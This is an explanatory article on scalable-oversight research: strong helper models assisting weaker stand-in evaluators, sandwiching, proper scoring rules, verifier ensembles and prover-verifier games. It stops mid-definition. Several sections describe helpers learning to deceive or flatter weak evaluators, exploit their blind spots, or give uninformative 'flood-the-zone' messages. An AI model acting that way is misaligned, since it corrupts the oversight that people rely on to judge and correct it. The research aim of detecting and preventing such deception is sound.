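# Training strong models to help weaker models that stand in for humans

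## What does it mean to train a strong model to help a weaker stand-in?

Training a strong model to help a weaker one is an approach in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers pair a capable language model with a less capable one that stands in for a human evaluator, and reward the capable model according to how much its output helps the weaker one. The weaker model may have to judge whether an answer is correct, or solve the problem itself with the stronger model's advice. The approach belongs to *scalable oversight*, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, rewards or critiques, even after they pass human level.

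The need for it comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. In RLHF, people read pairs of responses and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences and gives each new response a numerical reward. Only differences between rewards matter, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, so nobody has to grade on a consistent absolute scale. Training then shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

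Truth affects this process only through the evaluators' opinion of what they read, so someone who cannot follow a proof can only reward proofs that look right. BlueDot Impact's *What is weak to strong generalisation* says that RLHF works while evaluators can still tell good behaviour from bad. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, lists typical judgements, such as which of two responses is better, whether a statement is true, and whether an agent harmed someone during a long task. He says developers can pay people to answer such questions for now, but the questions will eventually become too hard.

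One approach is to train a stronger model, the *helper*, to make the evaluator better at judging. Some papers call the helper a prover, teacher, critic or debater. The weaker model that takes the human evaluator's place is the *stand-in*, which some papers call a verifier, judge or student. The experimenter also has the *ground truth*, the known correct answers, which the stand-in does not see when it judges. The experimenter uses ground truth to check whether the stand-in reached the right conclusion, and many methods also use it in the reward. But nobody has ground truth for the problems that motivate this work. A method must therefore either train the helper on problems with known answers and rely on what it learns carrying over to problems without them, or keep ground truth out of training and use it only to check the result.

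### Reward, and the penalty for drifting

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores for its own responses, so it doesn't need examples of correct ones. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes this update as the same one used in ordinary training on text, where the model learns to make a given passage more probable, except that the passages are the model's own responses and each one counts in proportion to its reward.

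Any weak evaluator's score is an imperfect measure of quality, so training a model to raise that score can eventually make its work worse. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write short stories, using a grader of about the same strength. A much stronger model also scored the stories, but its scores weren't used for training in this run. The stronger model's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps, while the weak grader's scores kept rising.

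A common brake is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training algorithm then maximises

reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start, and β sets how much drift costs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For the next word v it is the sum, over all possible words, of π(v) × log(π(v)/π₀(v)). Suppose the starting model gave two words a chance of 50% each. If training has moved them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms); at 99% and 1% it is about 0.64; with no change it is zero. The penalty keeps a helper writing ordinary prose instead of odd strings that happen to move the stand-in. It offers less protection against a well-written falsehood, which may cost no more drift than a well-written truth.

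### One training loop

In the simplest arrangement the stand-in, A, tries to solve problems, and the helper, B, comments on its attempts.

1. A receives a problem and writes a draft solution. It can add questions for B.
2. B works on the problem too, reads A's draft and writes comments or answers A's questions.
3. A reads the comments and writes a new solution.
4. A grader compares both of A's solutions with the ground truth.
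5. B's reward is the improvement from the first solution to the second. The training algorithm updates B, and the loop starts again with a new problem.

Suppose A solves 4 of 10 problems alone and 7 of 10 with B's comments. The difference, 30 percentage points, is the *uplift*. This total can hide harmful comments, because A reaches 7 whether B's comments repair three wrong drafts and spoil none, or repair four and spoil one that was right. Scoring each problem separately (+1 for a repair, −1 for a spoiled draft, 0 for no change) gives an average of 0.3 in both cases, but it assigns the −1 to the comment that spoiled the draft.

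B's measured contribution also depends on what "alone" means, because A gets two attempts when B helps and one when B doesn't. If A would have solved 5 of 10 problems just by trying again, B's comments account for two extra problems, not three. *WST* (2025), which trains one model to write instructions for another, allows for this kind of noise by averaging the student model's scores over ten attempts without instructions and using that average as the baseline. The reward is positive only if the student does better than the baseline.

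An average over ten problems doesn't show which comments to reinforce, so B can write several comments on the same draft, say four, and A revises the draft once for each. If only the second comment leads to a correct solution, the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The second comment becomes more likely because its reward is 0.75 above the mean, while the other three, at 0.25 below, become less likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm used in both *WST* and the experiments by Ye and Benton, relies on this comparison within a group. Subtracting the score of A's draft doesn't affect the comparison, because that score is the same for all four comments, but it does matter for measuring how much B helps.

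B could earn the full reward by giving A the finished solution to copy. One way to check for this is to add a third model, C, that is weaker than A. C receives the problem and A's draft, once with B's comments and once without. If even C can solve the problem with the comments but not without them, B has probably given away too much. The experimenter can then favour hints suited to A's level.

B gets no reward in this loop for praising a wrong draft, because A's solution stays wrong. Whether B would learn to help A rather than flatter or mislead it is a harder question. The stand-in also doesn't have to write solutions. In prover–verifier games, for instance, the helper writes the whole solution and the stand-in only judges whether it is correct.

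### Why researchers use a model in the evaluator's place

The most obvious reason to use a weaker model in place of people is cost. Ye and Benton used on the order of 100,000 graded samples when they trained directly on their strong model's grades to find out how good the results could get. If a person spent ten minutes grading each sample, the work would take about 16,700 hours. At $20 an hour, the minimum that the data-labelling company Surge AI paid participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, wages for a single training run would be about $333,000. Even a small trial with people also usually takes weeks to set up, while a researcher can try a new protocol on a weaker model the same afternoon they think of it.

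Models are also easier to test twice. A person who has already seen a problem with help can't then attempt it fresh, so Bowman and colleagues had to use separate sets of questions for people working with and without assistance. A frozen model keeps no memory between runs, so the experimenter can give it the same question with and without help, and repeat each run as many times as needed to average out the noise.

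Researchers can also set the size of the gap between the strong model and its stand-in, whereas with people they have to take the gap as they find it. They can choose a smaller model as the stand-in, or use a fairly good one and withhold something from it, such as the document that the question is about. They can then test whether a method that works across a small gap still works across a wide one, which is what matters for models beyond human ability.

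A stand-in has to follow instructions well enough to take part, which limits how much weaker than the strong model it can be. In a post on the forum LessWrong, written when GPT-4 was the strong model of the day, Ansh thought that models were barely capable enough for this, which ruled out a large gap. That constraint has since loosened, and models with under two billion parameters can now write comments that a larger model can use. Ansh also describes a way to make the stand-in more like a competent person, by training it on some ground-truth labels that the experimenter has set aside and that no other model sees.

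A subtler difficulty is that the two models' goals may not conflict. If the helper and the stand-in are a large and a small version of the same well-behaved assistant, the stand-in's best policy is to ask the helper for the answer and copy it. This raises accuracy but shows nothing about oversight, because the stand-in has nothing to guard against. Researchers therefore often have to create a conflict themselves, for example by instructing a strong model to argue for a wrong answer.

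### Sandwiching

Much of this work uses an experimental design originally meant for human participants. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing tasks on which a model knows more than one group of people and less than another. The design is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. The less able group must get the model to perform as well as the more able group could have made it perform. In one of her examples, people who know only one of the two languages try to train a translation model to the standard that bilingual people would reach. *Confirmation bias* (2025) finds an earlier form of the idea in 2019 work by Irving and Askell.

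In the setup Bowman and colleagues describe, the non-experts understand the task and want it done properly but lack some of the skill or knowledge it requires. In the inner loop, they use the model in any way they like, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts evaluate the result only after the non-experts are satisfied with it. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight technique and repeat the process until they can say whether techniques of that type are good enough. The aim is a technique that non-experts get right on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to evaluate the result when a model surpasses every expert. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success as the gap between what a model achieves under non-expert supervision and under expert supervision.

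Bowman and colleagues simplified the full design for their first experiment by not training the model and by using answer keys instead of experts. Participants used a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions from two datasets: MMLU, which is mostly practice exam questions, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories about 5,000 words long. A five-minute limit on QuALITY made ordinary readers non-experts, because they could not finish the story. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

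| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Best result from the model alone | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

With the model's help, people scored 18 points higher on MMLU and 28 points higher on QuALITY, and they also outscored the model alone. They had learned to question it, for instance by asking about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question and restarting the conversation in between. The result is encouraging, but each figure for people rests on only four participants and 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues had hired five people for each task and excluded the top scorer on each, whose score without help (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) was too high for a non-expert. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to observe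 cases where assistance doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which no overseer of a superhuman model would.

Participants' confidence rose along with their accuracy, and sometimes exceeded it. On the MMLU questions where the combined vote indicated near-certainty, 81% of the answers were right. Participants at times accepted a false claim because the model made it sound plausible and they had few ways to check it. *Confirmation bias* notes that in other studies of people working with AI, the benefit depended heavily on the task.

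Some readers who commented on Cotra's post doubted that the problem would be so easy to solve. One compared the non-expert to a business owner who knows roughly what a contract should achieve but knows no law, and the model to a lawyer who knows the law but not what the client wants. People have faced that problem for centuries, the commenter wrote, and an owner who is also an expert in law would still usually get a much better contract. The same commenter, or another with similar doubts, expected outputs "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for and that no data from the experts should enter the training. Another comment proposed an easier first test of whether people supervise better with a tool than without it. This test again measures uplift, and it requires no expert.

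Replacing the non-expert with a weak model turns sandwiching into the setup of helper, stand-in and ground truth. Models can fill the other roles too, so it helps to check which person a model is replacing. Ye and Benton also describe their work as sandwiching, but their strong model stands in for the human expert, and the weak models are the writer being trained and its grader. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) keeps the weak model as evaluator and studies a question closer to training, whether a debate lets a weak judge reward a stronger model's answers more accurately.

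### Three methods that look similar

In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, a strong model trains on labels from a weak model. The hope is that the strong model will learn the task but not the weak model's mistakes. The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*, which Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* explains as a score between 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1, where it does as well as it possibly could. If the teacher scores 60%, the trained strong model scores 75% and its best possible score is 80%, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points between them, which gives 0.75.

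The two methods are easy to confuse because both use a weak model to stand in for people. Here, though, nobody helps the weak model, so its labels stay poor and the result depends on what the strong model learns from them. A helper, by contrast, is rewarded for its effect on the weak model's conclusions. Ansh describes the choice as one between making the overseer stronger and making the student generalise better from a weak overseer, and recommends combining the two. For example, a person could ask the model to criticise both of its own responses before choosing between them, and the reward model could then train only on the choices the person felt sure of.

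Leike is warier of relying on generalisation alone. He writes in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that relying on it for tasks nobody can evaluate takes a "leap of faith", and that a superhuman model could be expected to understand when its developers were taking that leap. OpenAI's *Weak to strong generalization* raises a separate problem, with the experiments. Future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's strong models imitate the errors of small ones, in which case the small-scale results would make the method look better than it is.

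*Distillation* trains a weak model on a strong model's outputs to make the weak model better. Helper training is meant to produce a good helper, so the experimenter can discard the stand-in afterwards, even if it has learned something too. Ye and Benton used distillation to improve the failing story grader. They trained the weak grader to reproduce the strong model's written assessments, collected new assessments as the stories changed, and then used the grader to train the writer. This recovered around 80% of the possible improvement, compared with 8% for the weak grader on its own. It also needed up to 20 times fewer assessments than training the writer directly on the strong model's marks.

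In the last of the three, the weak model helps the strong one. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, have the strong model write an answer, the weak model criticise it and the strong model revise it. The critic can help without knowing the solution, by pointing out that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs checking. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, a critic that solved 40% of the problems itself raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the gain was larger, from 61.6% to 72.1%.

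Part of that may come from the second attempt rather than the criticism, the same problem as in the loop with A and B. Jin and colleagues don't report a run in which the strong model revises without a critique, but they do report one with deliberately bad critiques, chosen where possible from cases in which a right answer had turned wrong. Given 16 tries at each IFEval task, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks without revising, 88.0% with the bad critiques, and 90.8% with the ordinary ones.

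The strong model was then trained to answer as it would have with a good critique in front of it. Its average accuracy on 121 held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round of training. The strong model itself improves at the task here, but nobody measures whether the weak model understands or judges anything better than before. *WST* reverses the roles in another way, by making the weaker model the teacher. The teacher's reward is almost the same as B's in the training loop, the student's score with help minus its score without.

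## How is the weaker model's judgement turned into a training signal?

In the loop with A and B, B's reward came from A's second solution. A stand-in can also accept or reject an answer, give a probability that the answer is correct, or score it on an open-ended scale. The training algorithm receives only the resulting number, so the helper can't learn from anything the number doesn't reflect.

### Forms of judgement

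In the simplest form, the stand-in reads a solution and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether it is correct. Verdicts are easy to compare with ground truth, but they don't show how confident the stand-in was. If an explanation raises its confidence in a correct answer from 55% to 95%, the verdict is still yes. If the stand-in accepts every output in a GRPO group, the helper learns nothing from that problem. Sampling the verdict many times and using the fraction of yeses recovers some of this information, but takes more compute.

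A graded judgement is easier to get from a language model, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The experimenter asks whether the solution is correct and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 0.56 and "no" has 0.14, with the rest spread over other words, the stand-in's estimated probability that the solution is correct is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.8. The experimenter can use this number as a probability only if the stand-in is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 are correct. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes prompted judges and reward models as noisy, often badly calibrated and prone to accepting wrong answers.

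An unbounded score usually comes from pairwise comparisons, as in RLHF. The Bradley–Terry model links the scores s of two responses, i and j, to the chance that an evaluator prefers i:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. Because only differences between scores count, a score of 3 doesn't mean that an answer is correct, and the better of two wrong proofs still gets the higher score. Scores also have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% takes another 2.3 points, so a helper can keep gaining reward long after the stand-in's choice is nearly certain. An experimenter who has correctness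 labels can give the scores a fixed meaning by training the model to predict whether each answer is correct. Prover–verifier games combine a score for how convincing a solution is with ground truth about whether it is correct.

When the experimenter has a reference answer, the training signal can be the probability that the stand-in would write that answer after reading the helper's explanation, so the stand-in doesn't have to judge anything. This probability shows small improvements, such as a hint that raises it from 0.02 to 0.10, even if the stand-in would still nearly always answer wrongly. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its words (five words at 0.9 each give 0.59), so researchers usually add the logarithms instead. This measure undervalues correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, and a helper can raise it by stating the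 answer.

A revised answer, unlike a verdict, shows whether the stand-in can use the help. It is slower because the stand-in has to write a whole solution, and it is noisy because each attempt is only right or wrong. If a hint gives the stand-in a 30% chance of success, four attempts will all fail 24% of the time, making the hint look worthless. A written critique, which the weak model produces in the experiments by Jin and colleagues, can contain more information than any of these forms. But it contains no number, so another model must grade it or act on it before it can affect a reward.

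### Scoring a belief against the truth

Suppose the stand-in's judgement is a probability q that a claim is true. The convincingness of the helper's output is q itself. Two standard measures compare q with the truth instead:

- The *logarithmic score* is ln(q) if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false. It is never above zero, and higher is better.
- The *Brier loss* is (q − y)², where y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower is better.

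According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus judge forecasters with the Brier score and the logarithmic score, respectively.

Take a helper whose explanation moves the stand-in's belief in a claim from 0.40 to 0.70.

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | −0.92 to −0.36 (gains 0.56) | −0.51 to −1.20 (loses 0.69) |
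| Brier loss | 0.36 to 0.09 (falls by 0.27) | 0.16 to 0.49 (rises by 0.33) |
| Convincingness | 0.40 to 0.70 (rises by 0.30) | 0.40 to 0.70 (rises by 0.30) |

Convincingness rewards the helper equally for informing and deceiving the stand-in. The other two measures reward it for moving the stand-in towards the truth and penalise it for moving the stand-in away. If half of all claims are true, a helper that makes every claim this much more believable loses 0.07 per claim on the logarithmic score but gains 0.30 on convincingness. If 80% are true, the same helper gains on the logarithmic score on average, but it can still gain more by leaving the stand-in doubtful about the false claims. An algorithm that compares explanations of the same claim will favour the less persuasive ones whenever the claim is false.

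Any reward that depends on the truth would get the signs in the table right. Even the absolute loss, |y − q|, falls by 0.30 for the true claim and rises by 0.30 for the false one, but it has a weakness when the helper isn't certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their actual probabilities, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. The helper is the forecaster here, since its explanation sets the stand-in's belief.

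Let p be the probability that the claim is true, given everything the helper knows. The expected Brier loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. The expected logarithmic score, p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), also peaks only at q = p. The expected absolute loss is p + q(1 − 2p), which is linear in q. When p is above one half, this loss is lowest at q = 1, so the helper minimises it by making the stand-in certain of any claim that is more likely true than false.

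Suppose the helper's evidence supports a belief of 0.70 and the stand-in starts with a belief of 0.40. The helper can pass on its actual uncertainty or make the stand-in certain. The table shows the helper's average benefit in each case.

| Reward | Belief moves to 0.70 | Belief moves to 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in convincingness | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Fall in absolute loss | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Fall in Brier loss | 0.09 | 0 |
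| Gain in logarithmic score | 0.18 | minus infinity |

Under the Brier loss, overstating the case removes the whole benefit, because 1.00 is as far from 0.70 as 0.40 was. *Scoring Rules*, an online text on forecasting, describes the Brier rule as a fix for a naive scheme that pays forecasters an amount equal to the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The fix adds a quadratic penalty that discourages them from pushing a forecast all the way to 0 or 1.

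The two proper scores differ most on confident mistakes. If the stand-in's belief in a true claim drops from 0.01 to 0.001, the logarithmic score falls by 2.30, while the Brier loss rises by only 0.02. The logarithmic score thus heavily penalizes a helper for leaving the stand-in sure of something false, but a few such cases can outweigh the rest of a training batch unless the score is capped. On a question with several options, the logarithmic score is the logarithm of the likelihood described earlier, so it depends only on the probability of the correct option. The Brier loss adds up the squared errors over all the options. If the correct option has probability 0.70, the Brier loss is 0.12 when the other 0.30 is spread evenly over three wrong options and 0.18 when it is all on one.

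Both scores need ground truth for every training problem, whereas convincingness needs no labels at all.

### Preparing the stand-in

The quickest way to get a stand-in is to prompt a small model to judge. But a small model can fail at judging for mundane reasons, such as misreading the instructions or favouring whichever answer comes first, and a helper trained against it may learn to work around these quirks. Human evaluators would have been told what counts as correct and practised on examples.

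Ansh proposes fine-tuning the small model on held-out labels, which gives it something like that practice on the kind of problems used in the experiment. The model learns the task and the standard of correctness, and its probabilities become better calibrated on similar problems. It still makes mistakes on problems that are too hard for a small model. Fine-tuning should make it more like a competent person with limited ability. Leike describes the same preparation for weak-to-strong experiments in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The weak supervisor trains on half of the labelled data, then labels the other half for the strong model.

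Ansh's condition that no other model sees such labels matters because the strong model represents a system whose work nobody can grade. If it learned from correct labels directly, a good result would show only that ordinary supervised training works. Read strictly, the condition rules out rewarding the strong model with a logarithmic or Brier score on the same problems, since both bring ground truth into its training. Experimenters can give up the condition and use labels in the reward, or keep it and reward the strong model for convincing a stand-in that has learned to judge. The second choice depends on the stand-in being hard to fool, which fine-tuning doesn't guarantee. If correct solutions in its training data happen to be longer, the stand-in may learn to trust length, and the strong model will then learn to write at length.

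The experimenter must also decide whether to freeze the stand-in. A frozen stand-in gives the same output the same score throughout training, so the experimenter can tell whether the helper has changed. But it also keeps all its blind spots, and the helper has the whole of training to find them. Retraining the stand-in on the helper's recent outputs, as Ye and Benton did with their story grader, can correct blind spots as they appear. Scores from different rounds are then no longer comparable, but the experimenter can solve this by using a frozen copy for measurement.

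The stand-in's training signal matters more than how often it is retrained. If it trains on labels that mark which outputs were correct, it can learn to resist the helper's misleading outputs. If both models train only for success at a shared task, the stand-in is likely to accept the helper's proposals without checking them.

### Combining several weak verifiers

One way to make a stand-in harder to fool is to combine several models with different weaknesses. Simply averaging their scores works badly when some of the models are much worse than others. In experiments by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, individual verifiers' success rates differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points. A weighted combination of 33 verifiers beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points when there was plenty of labelled data to set the weights. But when only 1% of the data was labelled, the accuracy of the weighted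 combinations fell by about 20% on average.

The Weaver system estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree with one another. It first converts every score to a yes or no and discards the least reliable verifiers. It then assumes that the remaining verifiers make mistakes independently of one another, given whether an answer is correct. Under that assumption, accurate verifiers agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones, so Weaver can infer which verifiers are accurate from the pattern of agreement.

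The simplest case has three verifiers, with half of the answers correct and each verifier equally reliable on right and wrong answers. Suppose the first and second agree 66% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 54%. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives the product of the two verifiers' edges over guessing, where an edge is twice the accuracy minus one. These products are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. The first verifier's edge squared is therefore 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, so its edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives accuracies of 70% and 60% for the other two. It requires no labels for individual answers, but it does require the share of answers that are correct, which Weaver estimates from a small labelled sample, typically 5 to 10 questions.

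The accuracies then determine how much each vote counts. If the first verifier accepts an answer and the other two reject it, a majority vote rejects it, but the weighted combination gives it a 72% chance of being correct, because the first verifier is 90% accurate and the other two are barely better than guessing.

To test Weaver, Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct write 100 answers to each question, and each method picked one. The figures are averages over four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions.

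| Method of choosing | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4 |
| Average of ten leading reward models | 69.1 |
| Most common answer | 72.2 |
| Best-ranked single reward model | 72.7 |
| Weaver | 87.7 |
| Perfect choice among the 100 | 91.9 |

The plain average was hardly better than taking the first answer, so most of the benefit came from knowing which verifiers to trust. Running all of them on every answer takes a lot of computation, which would be a serious obstacle in reinforcement learning, where the grader has to score every output. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model with about 400 million parameters to reproduce the combined score. It kept roughly 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for verification by up to 99.97%.

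The gains shrank as more verifiers were added, because different models tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions. Weaver also struggled on a set of competition problems for which few of the sampled answers were correct. If only 2 of 100 answers are correct, for example, a verifier that is 90% accurate will accept about 2 correct answers and 10 wrong ones.

All of this concerns choosing among answers that a fixed model has already written. Saad-Falcon and colleagues mention better labels for RLHF only as future work. An ensemble of verifiers would find it harder to score a helper in training, because the helper changes in response to the scores and can drift towards answers that the verifiers misjudge in the same way.

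### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback in light of the evaluator's mistakes instead of improving the evaluator to reduce them. Their starting example is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball. If the feedback is taken literally, the robot learns to hold its hand in front of the ball. If the experimenter knows that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp, the experimenter can infer from the same feedback that they value grasping.

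Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its *features*, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security vulnerability. The evaluator attaches a value to each feature. For a given piece of behaviour,

evaluator's score = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value)

true worth = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value)

The values are the same in both equations, so an experimenter who knows the scores and the beliefs can try to solve the first equation for the values and substitute them into the second.

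Suppose an evaluator reads two valid programs that both contain a vulnerability. The evaluator notices it only in the first, but the programs are otherwise identical. The first scores −2 and the second scores 1. The second score reflects validity alone, so validity is worth 1 and the noticed vulnerability lowered the first score by 3. Since the second program is also vulnerable, its true score is −2 as well. An ordinary reward model would be trained on the uncorrected score of 1.

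The correction fails if the evaluator always misses the vulnerability. The scores then contain no information about how vulnerabilities should be valued, and Lang and Forré show that even a reward function that rewards them would fit the feedback perfectly. An evaluator can therefore misread some cases, as long as they notice each kind of flaw that can occur at least some of the time. More generally, the feedback fully determines the reward function if the actual features of every behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the beliefs the evaluator formed about the examples.

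A commenter on Ansh's post suggested a related approach, in which the strong model interprets the weak teacher's preferences. If the strong model predicts that the teacher will prefer a response because of subtle flattery, it can treat that preference as a mistake and stop flattering. When it is unsure what the teacher wants, it can create test cases simple enough for the teacher to label well. These cases would supply the varied examples that the correction needs, but the approach relies on the strong model to act in good faith while it is the one being supervised.

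Nobody can list all the features a person cares about, let alone what they believe about each. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model can replace the exact list if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model allows, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity within it. They suggest looking for such a model in the internal activations of a large language model. The experimenter has a version of the language model that imitates the evaluator's understanding read what the evaluator saw, and trains a linear function to predict the evaluator's scores from its activations. The experimenter then applies the same function to the activations of the full-strength language model as it reads what actually happened, and uses the result as the reward.

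Lang and Forré propose imitating a human evaluator by prompting the model to think like a typical one, by fine-tuning it, or by using an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The checkpoint is again a weaker stand-in, but here it is meant to reproduce the evaluator's blind spots. They call this imitation the most speculative part of their proposal and report no experiments. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing what it represents internally. If the activations still represent a vulnerability that the evaluator missed, the function will learn from the evaluator's approval that vulnerabilities are harmless.

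The difficulty disappears when the evaluator's only handicap is missing information, such as a file the evaluator never saw opened. The same model can then serve both purposes. It is given only what the evaluator saw while the function is learned, and the full record afterwards. Lang and Forré suggest starting experiments with such cases.

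## Can a strong model learn to write answers that a weaker model can check?

A model rewarded for convincing a weaker model will eventually find the mistakes the weaker model makes. *Prover–verifier games* use this to train the weaker model. A strong model searches for wrong answers that a weak model accepts, the weak model trains on them, and the process repeats. Once the weak model is hard enough to fool, the easiest way to convince it should be to write a correct answer that it can follow.

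*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the games and tested them on toy problems with small neural networks. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to language models that solve maths problems. Both papers call the helper a *prover* and the stand-in a *verifier*. These names suit the games better because the strong model is trained part of the time to mislead the weak one.

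The names come from *interactive proofs*, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to persuade a limited but trusted verifier. The verifier can benefit because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, finding a handful of numbers in a list of a hundred that add up to exactly 10,000 may take an enormous search, but anyone can add up a handful that somebody else proposes.

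### The original game

In the game that Anil and colleagues designed, two networks are given a yes-or-no question about an input. The prover examines the input and sends the verifier a single message, and the verifier then gives a probability that the answer is yes. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the true answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gave to "yes", regardless of the true answer. The networks therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

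One of the toy problems is to decide whether the plus sign in an image is blue. Each image is 10 × 10 pixels and contains one small plus, either blue or red. The verifier can look at only part of the image, so it depends on the prover to tell it where to look. In training, the networks learn a procedure that nobody programmed into them. The prover sends the location of the blue plus if there is one. If there isn't, it sends the location of the patch that looks most like one, and the verifier looks there and answers no.

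High accuracy during training doesn't prove that the verifier is checking anything. It might have learned to spot some irrelevant difference between the prover's messages in the two cases. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by using an optimiser to adjust the messages directly. The verifier still recognised every blue plus. It rejected all the false cases with the retrained prover and 99% of them with the optimised messages.

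A comparison verifier, trained alongside a fully cooperative prover whose objective was always for the verifier to give the right answer, also recognised every blue plus. But under attack it rejected none of the false cases, since its training had never required it to guard against misleading messages. (The captions correctly call these rejection figures specificity. The tables label them "precision", which can't be zero for a verifier that recognises every true case.) The figures come from the best of four training runs, at the point where the verifier best withstood attack, so they show what the game can produce, but not how reliably.

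### Why the verifier has to move first

In these games, a player moves by settling on a strategy, which for a neural network means its weights. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, most of which reward bad behaviour. The versions differ in who moves first and when the players learn which problem they face.

If the verifier chooses its strategy after the problem is set, it can succeed without learning to check. For example, if the problem's answer is yes, always answering yes is a perfect strategy.

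If the prover moves first, it does best by being uninformative. Suppose half of the answers are yes, and the prover commits to sending a valid proof whenever one exists and a recognisably different message otherwise. The verifier responds by answering every problem correctly, so it gives "yes" a probability of zero on half of them, and the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover instead commits to always sending the same message, the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss is −log₂(0.5) = 1. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people stop trying to find the truth.

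If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, a good protocol is stable, but so is a useless one in which the prover writes no proofs and the verifier ignores its messages. Neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, since the verifier would ignore any proof the prover wrote and the messages contain no proof for the verifier to use.

In the version that works, the verifier commits to a strategy before it knows the problem. The prover then chooses the best reply to that strategy, and the verifier has to plan for this. If there is any false proof that the verifier would accept, the prover will send it. Similarly, an examiner whose students can read the marking rules in advance has to write rules without loopholes. Game theorists call the outcome a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader has chosen the best strategy given how the follower will respond,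 and the follower has responded as well as it can.

Training neural networks this way is difficult because each verifier update would have to account for how it changes the prover's best reply. Anil and colleagues instead alternated between updating the two networks, as if both moved simultaneously. In one experiment, they updated the verifier five times for every prover update. After training, they froze the verifier and attacked it to test whether training had reached the right kind of equilibrium.

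### Completeness and soundness for written solutions

Kirchner and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a maths problem x, for which the prover π writes a full solution z. The verifier judges whether the solution's final answer is correct. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The verifier's score v(x, z), between 0 and 1, is the solution's convincingness. They define checkability by two conditions:

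- *Completeness*: for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
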